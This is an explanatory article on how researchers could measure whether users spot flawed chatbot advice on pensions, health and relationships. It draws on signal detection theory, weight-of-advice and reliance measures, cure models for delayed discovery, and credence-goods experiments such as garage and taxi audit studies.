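# Measuring whether people can recognise poor AI advice on health, money and relationships

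## Why bad advice on health, money and relationships is hard to spot

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude advise people on whether to see a doctor about a pain, when to start drawing a pension and whether to forgive a partner. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, found that people sought personal guidance in roughly 6 percent of about 639,000 conversations, and that half of those concerned health, relationships or money. AARP, an American organisation for older people, cites an August 2025 survey in which 59 percent of Generation X and 30 percent of baby boomers had asked an AI for financial advice.

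A user who notices that AI advice is bad loses a few minutes, while one who doesn't may live with the consequences for years. Researchers need two quantities to know how often each happens. The recognition rate is the share of flawed advice that users doubt or reject when they receive it. The discovery delay is the time between receiving flawed advice and realising that it was flawed. Both are hard to measure, as an ordinary decision about retirement shows.

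### From the question to the discovery

In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, finance professor Pawan Jain describes Suzy, an invented but realistic user who is 63 and has just retired. She asks a chatbot when to start Social Security, the American state pension, and how to handle her savings. The chatbot tells her to claim now and convert part of her retirement savings plan, and explains why. She does both. The answer doesn't account for her spouse, who is younger and in poor health. It also leaves out that the conversion will raise her premiums for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, two years later.

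Americans born in 1960 or later get their full pension at 67, and according to AARP, claiming at 63 reduces it by 25 percent. Claiming early isn't necessarily wrong, since the Social Security Administration's *When To Start Receiving Retirement Benefits* says that no single age is best for everyone and that a person who lives to the average life expectancy collects about the same total either way. But if Suzy earned more than her spouse, claiming early also lowers what the agency can pay the spouse after her death. Waiting matters more if the spouse is younger and may draw that money for decades, and less if the spouse is in poor health and may not outlive her. A competent planner would ask about the spouse's age and health before recommending anything.

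Suzy can miss the flaw in the advice when she reads it, decides whether to believe it, acts on it, sees the results, or looks for what caused them.

A chatbot's advice can be poor even if every sentence in it is true, because the chatbot may have failed to ask about something important, such as the age and health of the user's spouse. Users can notice the gap only if they already know that these facts matter, which is the sort of thing they went to the chatbot to find out. MIT Sloan, a business school, reports that chatbots did better on financial questions when the prompt spelled out assumptions about life expectancy, living costs and job risk, but users rarely supply such details unprompted.

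Whether someone believes an AI's answer depends heavily on how it looks. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users who got legal advice from AI, found that the advice drew its credibility from its form. A minority of users compared several models or asked other people on Reddit about the answer, but most reported no check before acting. Reddit posts leave out a good deal, so some of these users may have checked without mentioning it.

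People can also make mistakes when they act on the advice. The Star's *Feeling ‘amateur’ at retirement planning, they asked AI for help* (2026) describes a woman who followed a chatbot's retirement advice and also saw a human adviser. The adviser noticed that the money she had already invested was still in her old fund settings, and asked how much she planned to spend each month and how long she expected to live, which she and the chatbot had not discussed. She learned what she had missed because she consulted someone else. Suzy never does, and Jain regards her not making that phone call as the real harm, since a confident answer left her with no reason to make it.

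If Suzy's full pension would have been $1,000 a month, she now gets $750, on time, and nothing about the deposit looks wrong. By 67 she has collected $36,000 that she would not have had if she had waited. After that she gets $250 a month less than she would have, but those losses take another twelve years to cancel out the $36,000, ignoring interest and cost-of-living increases. If she dies before 79, claiming at 63 will have paid her more. She will never see any loss to her spouse, because it begins only after her death.

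People who discover a mistake late may be unable to fix it. For example, the Social Security Administration's *Cancel your benefits application* explains that a claimant can withdraw an application only once, within twelve months of approval, and must repay everything received. After that, the lower rate from claiming early is usually permanent.

People can notice a loss without knowing that bad advice caused it. When the Medicare premium goes up, Suzy has to connect the bill with a chat from two years before. Auditors have documented a similar real case involving government staff instead of a chatbot. American widows and widowers with two entitlements can often draw the survivor's benefit first and let their own pension grow until 70. *Higher Benefits for Dually Entitled Widow(er)s* (SSA Office of Inspector General, 2018) examined a random sample of 50 people who had started both at once,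 and found that 41 would have qualified for a higher monthly benefit by delaying their own pension. The auditors calculated that one widow, who had applied in January 2011, had received $13,000 less by September 2017 than she could have. The agency writes to widows and widowers who could gain from a higher pension, but these people didn't get the letter because they had already claimed theirs. The auditors worked from agency records and staff interviews, so nobody knows how many of the 41 had noticed the shortfall themselves.

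The problem persisted eight years later. The SSA Office of Inspector General's *SSA Needs to Take Steps to Ensure Widow(er)s Are Appropriately Paid* (2026) estimated that another 5,367 people had missed out on $113.8 million, or about $21,000 each. The auditors could not determine whether staff had explained the option to the people sampled, because staff had not consistently recorded the conversations. If auditors with access to the files cannot trace a loss to what someone said or failed to say, a user who only partly remembers a chat will often fail too.

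### Flawed advice and bad outcomes

Advice is flawed if competent judges would reject it based on the facts available when the user received it, regardless of what happened afterwards. If Suzy dies at 70, claiming early will have paid her more than waiting, but the advice was still flawed because it didn't take her spouse into account. A planner who weighed everything and recommended waiting until 67 gave sound advice, even if she dies at 66 before receiving any payments.

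People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the quality of thinking behind medical decisions, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, yet their ratings also depended on the outcome. Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023)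 repeated the experiment online with 692 people and found the bias again.

Baron and Hershey point out that someone who cannot see what the decision maker knew may reasonably take a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. Chatbot users are often in that position and have little else to go on. But results are an unreliable sign, so users who rely on them will blame sound advice that met with bad luck and go back for more of the flawed advice that happened to turn out well.

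### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a coat, before paying, by trying it on. A buyer can judge an experience good, such as a bottle of wine, only after opening it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after using them.

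*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the hypothetical example of a garage that replaces a car's whole engine when the car needs only a small adjustment. The owner can tell whether the problem is gone, but not whether the garage chose the right remedy, because the car runs either way.

Some advice is easier to judge. A user who asks a chatbot for a recipe will know whether it was good after cooking it. Advice on a large personal decision is usually a credence good, because the user makes the decision once, waits a long time for the result and never sees how the alternative would have turned out. This also depends on the user's expertise. Dulleck and Kerschbamer remark that a patient with medical training may not have this problem, since he can check the diagnosis himself. Similarly, a pension specialist could reject Suzy's answer on reading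 it. A recognition rate therefore describes particular users receiving particular advice, and it can change when either does.

### What hides the errors

Many illnesses clear up whatever the patient does, so someone with a cold or a strained back who follows useless advice will usually recover and may well credit the advice. Winand Emons's *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a patient who has lost a healthy appendix to an unnecessary operation and feels just as well as if he had needed it. Conversely, a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up can start to hurt, so the pain does not prove that the dentist missed something. Rare dangers are even harder to learn about from experience. If a symptom means something serious in one case out of fifty, advice to ignore it will look right to the other forty-nine users. Patients also seldom find out how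 the treatment they turned down would have gone.

The results of bad financial advice come slowly and are hard to separate from chance. For example, a fund might charge one percentage point a year more than an equivalent fund, with returns that typically swing 15 points either side of their average. After 25 years, chance alone still shifts the average annual return by about 3 points in either direction, three times the effect of the extra charge. A saver won't detect the extra charge by watching her balance, but she could find it in a minute by comparing the two funds' fees, if she knew to look. Other errors stay hidden until some event exposes them. Jain, in Live Science, mentions the tax mistake that surfaces in an audit and the plan for drawing down savings that fails only when the stock market slumps.

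An adviser on relationships hears only one side of the story. A woman who asks whether to cut off her brother describes the quarrel as she saw it, and only he may know the fact that would change the answer. If she follows advice to cut him off, she stops talking to the one person who could correct her, and nobody finds out how a reconciliation would have gone. Competent judges are also more likely to disagree about a family quarrel than about a pension rule, so researchers find it harder to decide which advice was flawed.

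### Why satisfaction measures neither quantity

The recognition rate measures how often people spot bad advice when it arrives, and the discovery delay measures how long they take to notice what they missed. Suzy would lose nothing if she doubted the advice in the first hour, but by the eleventh month she has to repay nearly a year's pension, and at 79 she can do little with the discovery. Researchers also have to count the users who never learn of the flaw, who make up the never-discovered share.

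Asking people whether they were happy with the advice is much easier than measuring whether they recognised its flaws, but satisfaction can stay the same while recognition varies widely. Suppose 95 of 100 users are satisfied and the other five have correctly spotted a flaw. If only those five answers were flawed, users recognised every flaw. If 50 were flawed, they recognised one in ten. Satisfaction is 95 percent in both cases. Users also usually rate a conversation when it ends, before they have seen what follows from the advice. *Credible, Not Always Correct* reports that the trust that helps distressed people persevere with a legal problem may also make them less careful about errors. The users who feel best served could therefore be among the least likely to catch one.

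Asking people about their losses does not reliably show how often they received bad advice. Jain's article in Live Science cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19 percent said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Jain thinks the figure is probably too low, since people can report only the losses they noticed. But it could also overstate how often the advice was flawed, because sound investments sometimes lose money and outcome bias can lead people to blame whoever recommended them. Researchers would have to judge the advice itself to know which error is larger.

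Sociologists of law faced a similar difficulty when they studied injuries that never lead to a complaint. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the process from injury to complaint into naming (seeing that one has suffered harm), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). The paper says that most cases drop out early and that naming may be the most important stage, although it is the hardest to study. Researchers must distinguish people who are ill without knowing it from people who are well, and questions about symptoms tend to change what both groups perceive. Asking chatbot users whether advice was good carries the same risk, because the question can make them doubt advice they had not doubted before.

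One suggestion is that aggregate figures can sometimes show how many people are unaware of a problem. If 30 percent of people exposed to a certain dose of radiation will develop cancer, and only 10 percent of those exposed know they are ill, then two-thirds of the sick are unaware of it. This calculation works because the 30 percent doesn't come from the patients' own reports. For advice, independent judges have to decide how much of it was flawed before researchers can work out what share of the flawed advice users caught.

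## How recognition and delay can be put into numbers

Once independent judges have sorted a set of answers into flawed and sound, researchers can compare those verdicts with users' own assessments of the same answers. As an invented example, suppose users receive 1,000 answers and the judges find 200 of them flawed.

| | Flawed answers | Sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| User doubts | 60 | 120 |
| User accepts | 140 | 680 |
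| Total | 200 | 800 |

Users doubted 60 of the 200 flawed answers, so their recognition rate is 30 percent. They also doubted 120 of the 800 sound ones, which gives a false alarm rate (the share of sound advice that users doubt or reject) of 15 percent.

Researchers have to decide what counts as a doubt before they can fill in the table. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) asked people whether their teammates were humans or AIs and let them answer "not sure", but left those answers out of the calculation. A similar question arises when a user accepts a chatbot's answer but plans to check it with the pension office. Counting such users as doubters raises the recognition rate, but it also raises the false alarm rate if people plan to check sound answers too.

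### Why recognition needs a false alarm rate

A recognition rate of 30 percent does not by itself show that users have any ability to spot bad advice. A user who doubted three answers in ten at random would also catch about 30 percent of the flawed ones, and a user who doubted every answer would catch them all.

Misinformation researchers ran into this problem with Bad News, an online game in which players learn the tricks of fake news by spreading it. In early tests, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game than before. But *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) recounts a reanalysis which found that, in all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of headlines in general and no better at telling true from fake. One of the exceptions was an Indian study with 1,002 participants. Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar experiment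 with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the two sets of headlines in the opposite order, and found no improvement in either half.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures the ability to tell things apart separately from general suspicion. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory assumes that each answer gives the user an impression of how wrong it is. Flawed answers seem more wrong on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, because some sound answers look odd and some flawed ones look perfect. The user doubts any answer that seems wrong enough to pass a threshold.

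Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(recognition rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 30 percent becomes −0.524 and 15 percent becomes −1.036. The users in the table have a d′ of about 0.51. Users who doubt flawed answers as often as sound ones have a d′ of 0. Users who doubted 84 percent of flawed answers and 16 percent of sound ones would have a d′ of about 2.

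The criterion, c, describes where users set their threshold, which is their general readiness to accept or doubt advice:

c = −½ × [z(recognition rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

In the example c is 0.78, and a positive value means that users lean towards accepting answers. Suppose the chatbot's maker adds a warning that answers may contain mistakes, and users lower their threshold for doubt enough to catch 60 percent of the flawed answers. If their d′ stays at 0.51, they will also doubt about 40 percent of the sound ones. A study that measured only recognition would show that it had doubled after the warning, even though users had become no better at telling good answers from bad.

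The two problems have different remedies. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It compares people with a rational decision maker facing the same task, and calculates separately what they lose by following the AI too often or too rarely and what they lose by failing to tell one situation from another. A warning can help with the first kind of loss, but does little for people who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists noticing the relevant cues among the preconditions for monitoring an AI system, and points out that a poorly designed interface or too little time can make this harder. Suzy, the invented retiree, had plenty of time, but her chatbot's answer contained no cue for her to notice.

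The formula for d′ cannot be used when a user doubts none or all of the answers in a column, because z is then infinite. The correction in *Socially fluent AI* adds 0.5 to the number of doubts and 1 to the number of answers, so a user who doubted none of ten flawed answers gets a rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5 percent. The formula also assumes that impressions of flawed answers vary as much as impressions of sound ones. Researchers can avoid this assumption by asking for ratings rather than yes-or-no answers, as Seabrooke and colleagues did. They calculated the two rates at every point of a seven-point scale, plotted one against the other and measured the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Their participants averaged 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it.

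### What a doubt is worth

Users in the example doubted 180 answers and were right about 60 of them, or one in three. That fraction depends on how common flawed answers are as well as on the users. If b is the share of answers that are flawed, R the recognition rate and F the false alarm rate, then

share of doubts that are right = bR / [bR + (1 − b)F]

Suppose the same users move to a better chatbot, whose answers are flawed only 5 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, they doubt 15 of the 50 flawed ones and about 143 of the 950 sound ones. Their doubts are right about one time in ten, although their d′ and criterion haven't changed. In an experiment in which half of the answers are flawed, two-thirds of the same users' doubts would be right. Experimenters often include many flawed answers so that they have enough to analyse, and anyone who applies the result to a real chatbot has to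 recalculate it with a realistic share of flawed answers.

Seabrooke and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue against general scepticism about the news. Most people come across more true stories than false ones, so teaching them to distrust everything probably does more harm than good.

Acceptance is also weak evidence that an answer is sound. In the original example, 17 percent of the answers users accepted were flawed, compared with 20 percent of all answers.

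### Weight of advice

Many experiments don't ask whether people doubted the advice, and record how far they followed it instead. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces much of this work to the judge-advisor framework, in which a person (the judge) receives advice and decides what to do with it. When the answer is a number, researchers usually take a first estimate, show the advice and let the person revise. The weight of advice is

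(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a woman thinks she needs $400,000 to retire, a chatbot tells her $600,000 and she settles on $460,000, she has moved 30 percent of the way to the chatbot's figure, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. The average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than either alone, so moving halfway is often sensible and most people move too little.

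An average weight can describe behaviour that nobody shows. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) explain in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a person who ignores the advice 70 percent of the time and adopts it completely 30 percent of the time has an average weight of 0.3, but never moves 30 percent of the way towards the advice. An earlier study that plotted the individual weights found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. But in Love and colleagues' own experiment, where 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours, averaging was the most common strategy.

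The ratio is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out. If the woman had started at $598,000 and finished at $590,000, her weight would be −4, although her estimate had changed by little more than 1 percent.

More basically, the formula doesn't include the right answer, so a weight of 0.3 is too low if the chatbot was right and too high if its figure was nonsense. A low weight also doesn't show that someone spotted a flaw. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants gave their own judgement too much weight even after the experimenters told them how accurate they and the adviser were. Researchers can partly fix this by comparing the average weights people give to flawed and sound advice, since people who can tell the two apart should move less towards the flawed advice.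 But the comparison still requires a numerical answer and a first estimate, and someone asking whether to forgive a partner may have neither.

### Appropriate reliance

Measures of appropriate reliance count both overreliance (following wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting correct advice). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that used such measures. Most of the experiments also reported how many final decisions were correct, but accuracy is a poor measure of recognition. A person who accepts everything from an AI that is right 90 percent of the time will also be right 90 percent of the time, without recognising any of its mistakes.

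Eight of the experiments reported the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. For example, two people might each disagree with an AI 20 times, when the AI is right in ten cases and wrong in the other ten. If one person switches in just the ten cases where the AI is right, and the other in just the ten where it is wrong, both have a switch fraction of 50 percent.

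Two newer measures distinguish them. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where they started out right and the AI was wrong. The first person scores 100 percent on both measures and the second scores 0. Researchers need both because someone who never switches also scores 100 percent on relative self-reliance.

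Real participants tend to stick with their own answers. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on topics such as skin cancer and fake headlines. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time if the AI was wrong, but adopted the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time if it was right. If keeping one's own answer counts as doubting the AI, the recognition rate is 80 percent and the false alarm rate is 66 percent, which gives a d′ of only about 0.43.

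These figures leave out everyone who agreed with the AI from the start. The AI was wrong in 23 of every 100 cases, and in about 10 of those 23, the person had already made the same mistake. If these people kept their answers and researchers count their cases as missed flaws, the recognition rate falls from 80 percent to roughly 45. The false alarm rate also falls, to about 18 percent, because people had already agreed with much of the sound advice.

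Both newer measures leave out people who start out wrong, receive wrong advice and stay wrong. This omission matters a great deal for advice on health, money and relationships, where people often share the chatbot's mistake or have no opinion until they ask. Someone without a first answer can still doubt the advice, so the two-by-two table covers cases that these measures can't.

Raees and Papangelis also found that most studies score each decision separately and few look at how reliance develops over time. None of the measures so far tracks whether users later recognise a flaw they missed at first.

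### Discovery delay

Users in the example accepted 140 flawed answers. Some will learn of the flaw next month, some in ten years and some never. Records of when users discover the flaws are what medical statisticians call time-to-event data, which they also collect when they follow patients until a relapse or a death.

The hazard is the chance that a flaw still undiscovered at the start of a month is discovered during that month. It depends on the user's attention and on whether the user gets any feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a good record persuaded them 67 percent of the time and one with a bad record 21 percent. Without this feedback, the consistently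 right assistant persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the consistently wrong one 48 percent. For advice that produces no feedback, the hazard could stay close to zero however often the person uses the chatbot.

Censoring occurs when a study ends, or loses touch with someone, before researchers know whether or when a flaw would have come to light. If a user has noticed nothing after twelve months, researchers know only that the delay is longer than twelve months. Standard methods can use this partial information if people don't leave the study for reasons connected with discovery. Users who drop out because they are embarrassed about following bad advice would violate that condition. A user who dies without learning of the flaw belongs to the never-discovered share rather than the censored cases, since no discovery can follow.

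Ordinary survival models assume that the event happens to everyone eventually. Cure models drop this assumption. Statisticians developed them for diseases in which some patients never relapse, and Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, give the standard form:

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S_u(t)

For advice, S(t) is the share of missed flaws still undiscovered at time t, p is the share that users will eventually discover, and S_u(t) is the share of those discoverable flaws still undiscovered at time t. *Bayesian survival analysis with BUGS* (2020) calls the two parts of such a model incidence (whether the event ever happens) and latency (when it happens). In medicine, never having the event is a good outcome, but here it means that the user never discovers the flaw.

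Suppose that users recognise 30 percent of flawed answers at once, that half of the remaining 70 percent are discoverable, and that the hazard for these is 5 percent a month. After t months, the share of flawed answers that users know about is

30% + 35% × (1 − 0.95^t)

This comes to 31 percent after three weeks, 46 percent after a year and 63 percent after five years. It never exceeds 65 percent, because the other 35 percent stay hidden permanently.

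A measure of late discovery also needs a false alarm rate, because outcome bias will lead some users to reject sound advice later. If 1 percent of the users who still accepted one of the 680 sound answers turned against it each month, about 77 would have done so after a year, while about 32 users would have discovered a real flaw. If a survey then asked users whether they had since found out that the advice was bad, most of those who said yes would be mistaken.

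### What short studies miss

A three-week study of these users would find that they had recognised about 31 percent of the flaws, barely more than on the first day. The result would be the same if users could eventually find every missed flaw, but at half the speed, 2.5 percent a month. Researchers could therefore be wrong to conclude that people who miss a flaw at first hardly ever find it.

| Time since the advice | Half of missed flaws discoverable, at 5% a month | All missed flaws discoverable, at 2.5% a month |
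|---|---|---|
| At once | 30% | 30% |
| Three weeks | 31% | 31% |
| One year | 46% | 48% |
| Two years | 55% | 62% |
| Five years | 63% | 85% |
| Eventually | 65% | 100% |

Only one of the two scenarios has a large group of users who will never learn the truth. Yet even after a year the two differ by only 2 points, which chance could easily produce in a sample of 500 flawed answers.

Averaging the delays doesn't solve the problem. In the first world, people take 20 months on average to recognise discoverable flaws. Researchers who stopped after a year and averaged only the delays they had seen would report about six months, because every delay longer than a year would be missing.

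Mudunkotuwa and colleagues show the same effect in a leukaemia trial that followed patients for about seven years. They plotted the share of patients who had not yet died, relapsed or failed to respond to treatment. With the full data, the curve levelled off and stayed flat for more than a year before the end, which suggests that some patients will do well in the long run. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve was still falling. Without a plateau, researchers can't tell a patient who will never relapse from one who hasn't relapsed yet.

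The tutorial also describes a numerical check by the statisticians Selukar and Othus. Applied to advice, it divides the share of discoverable flaws still undiscovered at the end of the study by the share of all missed flaws still undiscovered. The follow-up is long enough if this ratio is below 0.05. In the first world, the ratio is 0.54/0.77, or 0.70, after one year and doesn't fall below 0.05 until almost six years have passed.

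A flat curve can also mislead, because real hazards are rarely constant. Suzy has little reason to suspect anything until her Medicare premium goes up two years after the conversation. A study of people like her that ended after 23 months might show a flat curve because many of them wouldn't see the higher bill until a month later. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend asking clinicians how likely late relapses are before fitting a cure model. For advice, researchers could ask financial planners, doctors or family therapists when a particular kind of mistake usually surfaces, and continue the study past that point.

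## What markets for human experts show about undetected bad advice

People got poor advice from doctors, mechanics and financial advisers long before chatbots existed. Economists have a theory of which kinds of bad service customers will notice, and have tested it in laboratory experiments and by sending undercover customers to real experts.

### Three ways to cheat a customer

Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin their survey of credence goods with a common tip for car owners, which is to ask the mechanic to leave any replaced parts in the trunk. The owner can then check whether he replaced them and, if she knows enough about cars, whether they were broken.

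An expert can serve a customer badly in three ways. In undertreatment, the customer needs an elaborate remedy but gets a simple one that doesn't solve the problem. In overtreatment, she gets an elaborate remedy when a simple one would have worked. In overcharging, she gets the simple remedy she needs but pays for the elaborate one.

Whether an expert prefers to do unnecessary work or to bill for work never done can depend on how busy he is. Dulleck and Kerschbamer read Darby and Karni's original 1973 paper as dealing with the first when experts have spare capacity, and the second when they have more customers than they can serve. A mechanic with an empty garage loses little by spending the afternoon on a needless repair, while a busy one would rather bill for the repair without doing it and start on the next car.

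An example shows what the customer can detect. A broken-down car is equally likely to need a minor repair, which costs the garage 2, or a major one, which costs it 6. The major repair fixes either fault, but the minor one fixes only a minor fault. A working car is worth 10 to its owner, and the garage charges 6 for a minor repair and 8 for a major one.

| Fault | What the garage does | Garage earns | Owner gains | What the owner sees |
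|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Major repair, charges 8 (honest) | 2 | 2 | Working car, bill of 8 |
| Major | Minor repair, charges 8 (undertreatment) | 6 | −8 | Broken car, bill of 8 |
| Minor | Minor repair, charges 6 (honest) | 4 | 4 | Working car, bill of 6 |
| Minor | Major repair, charges 8 (overtreatment) | 2 | 2 | Working car, bill of 8 |
| Minor | Minor repair, charges 8 (overcharging) | 6 | 2 | Working car, bill of 8 |

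The owner notices undertreatment because the car still doesn't run. Overtreatment and overcharging leave her with a working car and a bill of 8, exactly as an honest major repair does.

The garage earns most by always doing the minor repair and charging 8. An owner who expects this has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 8, so she would lose 3 on average and should stay away. If each side can make 1.6 by not trading and prices are whole numbers, she would pay at most 3 for the repair. That would leave the garage only 1 after its costs, so it won't trade at that price. Both are worse off than with honest repairs, which would have created an average of 6 for them to share.

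### What keeps experts honest

Liability means that the expert has to solve the problem, so the garage must do the major repair when the car needs it. It will still charge 8 every time, but the owner always gains 2, which is better than staying away. The garage has no reason to overtreat, because a needless major repair costs it 4 more and brings in the same 8.

Verifiability means that the customer can see what the expert did, so the expert can charge only for that. At prices of 6 and 8 the garage will still undertreat, because it earns 4 on a minor repair and only 2 on a major one. Prices must make both repairs equally profitable, as 6 and 10 do, so that the garage has no financial reason to recommend the wrong one. The owner then gains 4 from a minor repair and nothing from a major one, an average of 2. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that either liability or verifiability is enough for an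 efficient market, as long as customers are alike and go ahead with the expert who made the diagnosis.

Both safeguards work only if someone can establish the facts. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that a garage could show the customer a broken part from another car, and that a patient can hardly check what is in an infusion. Liability is hard to enforce when success depends partly on luck, as it often does in medicine.

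Liability for a bad repair is difficult to enforce when the failure comes late. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe a mechanic who replaces the gasket on a car's cooler when the whole cooler needs replacing. The car may run for some days before it leaks again. A longer warranty would cover such cases, but it would also cover breakdowns unrelated to the repair. The model assumes that the customer sees undertreatment at once. In practice she may see it later, and the longer the delay, the harder it is to blame the mechanic.

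Reputation can discipline experts only if customers know how well the experts served them. Customers who can't tell can seek a second opinion, but that takes time and money. Nobody would pay for one if all experts were honest, but experts could then cheat safely. Models therefore often predict that some experts cheat and some customers check. In one such model, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer summarise, experts are tempted to skip the work of diagnosis, and customers keep looking until two recommendations match. A match shows that both experts did the work, because there are too many possible answers for them to agree otherwise.

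### The laboratory test

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested the theory on 936 undergraduates in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, using the costs and values in the example above. Students played in groups of four sellers and four customers for 16 rounds, and the sellers set their own prices. The experimenters switched liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on and off in every combination, which gave 16 versions of the market. Reputation meant customers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before, and competition meant they could choose among the four sellers.

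After each round, customers learned their payoff and could work out whether the service had solved their problem. If it had, nobody told them whether they had needed the major service.

| Safeguards | Share of customers who traded | Undertreatment, among those who needed the major service | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
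| Liability | 82% | ruled out | 84% |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | ruled out | 81% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 14% |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicts. Verifiability alone did almost nothing, because it depends on the two services being equally profitable, and sellers set prices that made them so in only about 4 percent of cases. Most often they charged 6 and 8, which would have split the gains evenly if sellers had been honest but gave them a reason to undertreat.

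In the verifiability version, sellers whose prices gave them the same profit from either service still overtreated 40 percent of the customers who needed the minor one, compared with 5 percent across all prices. One explanation, reported by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, is that some sellers care about the customer's payoff as well as their own, and sometimes want to lower it. A seller who earns the same either way can harm the customer without losing money. A follow-up experiment found that fewer than a quarter of sellers behaved as the standard theory assumes.

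Reputation cut overcharging from 88 to 62 percent of the cases where it was possible, but had no clear effect on undertreatment. Competition lowered the average price paid from 7.08 to 5.35 and brought in more customers, but it didn't improve the service they received. With both competition and liability, the market achieved 92 percent of the possible gains. Sellers competed on price, which customers could see, and only liability made them provide enough service.

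Where sellers weren't liable, customers would have earned more by not trading. They earned an average of 1.00 with no safeguards and 1.06 with verifiability, compared with 1.6 for not trading. They learned from bad experiences, since 57 percent traded again in the round after a sufficient service and 32 percent after undertreatment. But Dulleck and colleagues note that this learning was slow, partly because customers who happened to need the minor service couldn't be undertreated.

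These figures give a rough ceiling on how much bad service customers could have discovered. Half of the customers needed the major service, so 100 trades without safeguards would include about 27 cases of undertreatment, 3 of overtreatment and 41 of overcharging. Customers could be sure that something was wrong only in the 27 cases of undertreatment, fewer than four in ten of the 71, even though they saw their payoff after every round of the laboratory experiment.

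In a more recent experiment, customers heard the diagnosis and the price before deciding whether to accept an offer. Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel (2026), in *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services*, found that about 60 percent of experts who saw a mild problem described it as serious, and that customers accepted about 80 percent of the high-priced offers. Customers accepted less often as the price rose. But they had no information about the problem, so they would refuse honest and dishonest experts equally often if both asked the same price, which in signal detection terms is a d′ of zero.

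### What undercover customers found

In an audit study, researchers send trained customers to real experts with a problem whose right answer the researchers already know. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe one they ran with colleagues in Athens, where undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides. In groups of three, the passengers took separate taxis, one after another, from the same stand to the same destination. One gave only the address, in Greek. Another also spoke Greek but added that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. Each carried a GPS logger, so the researchers could compare the routes and calculate the correct fare.

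Drivers took both kinds of newcomer on longer detours than the apparent local, adding roughly 5 percent to an average trip of 13 kilometres. But they overcharged 23 percent of the foreigners and only 6 percent of the Greek speakers. Taxi rates are the same throughout Greece, so a Greek from another town would know them even if he didn't know the streets. Drivers seem to have cheated passengers on whatever they thought the passengers couldn't check. Overcharging added about 25 percent, or about 3 euros, to the price of a trip, while the detours cost less than 1 euro on average.

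Passengers could have caught both tricks by following the route on a map and looking up the tariff. Vranceanu and colleagues write that drivers could take tourists the long way round before map apps became common.

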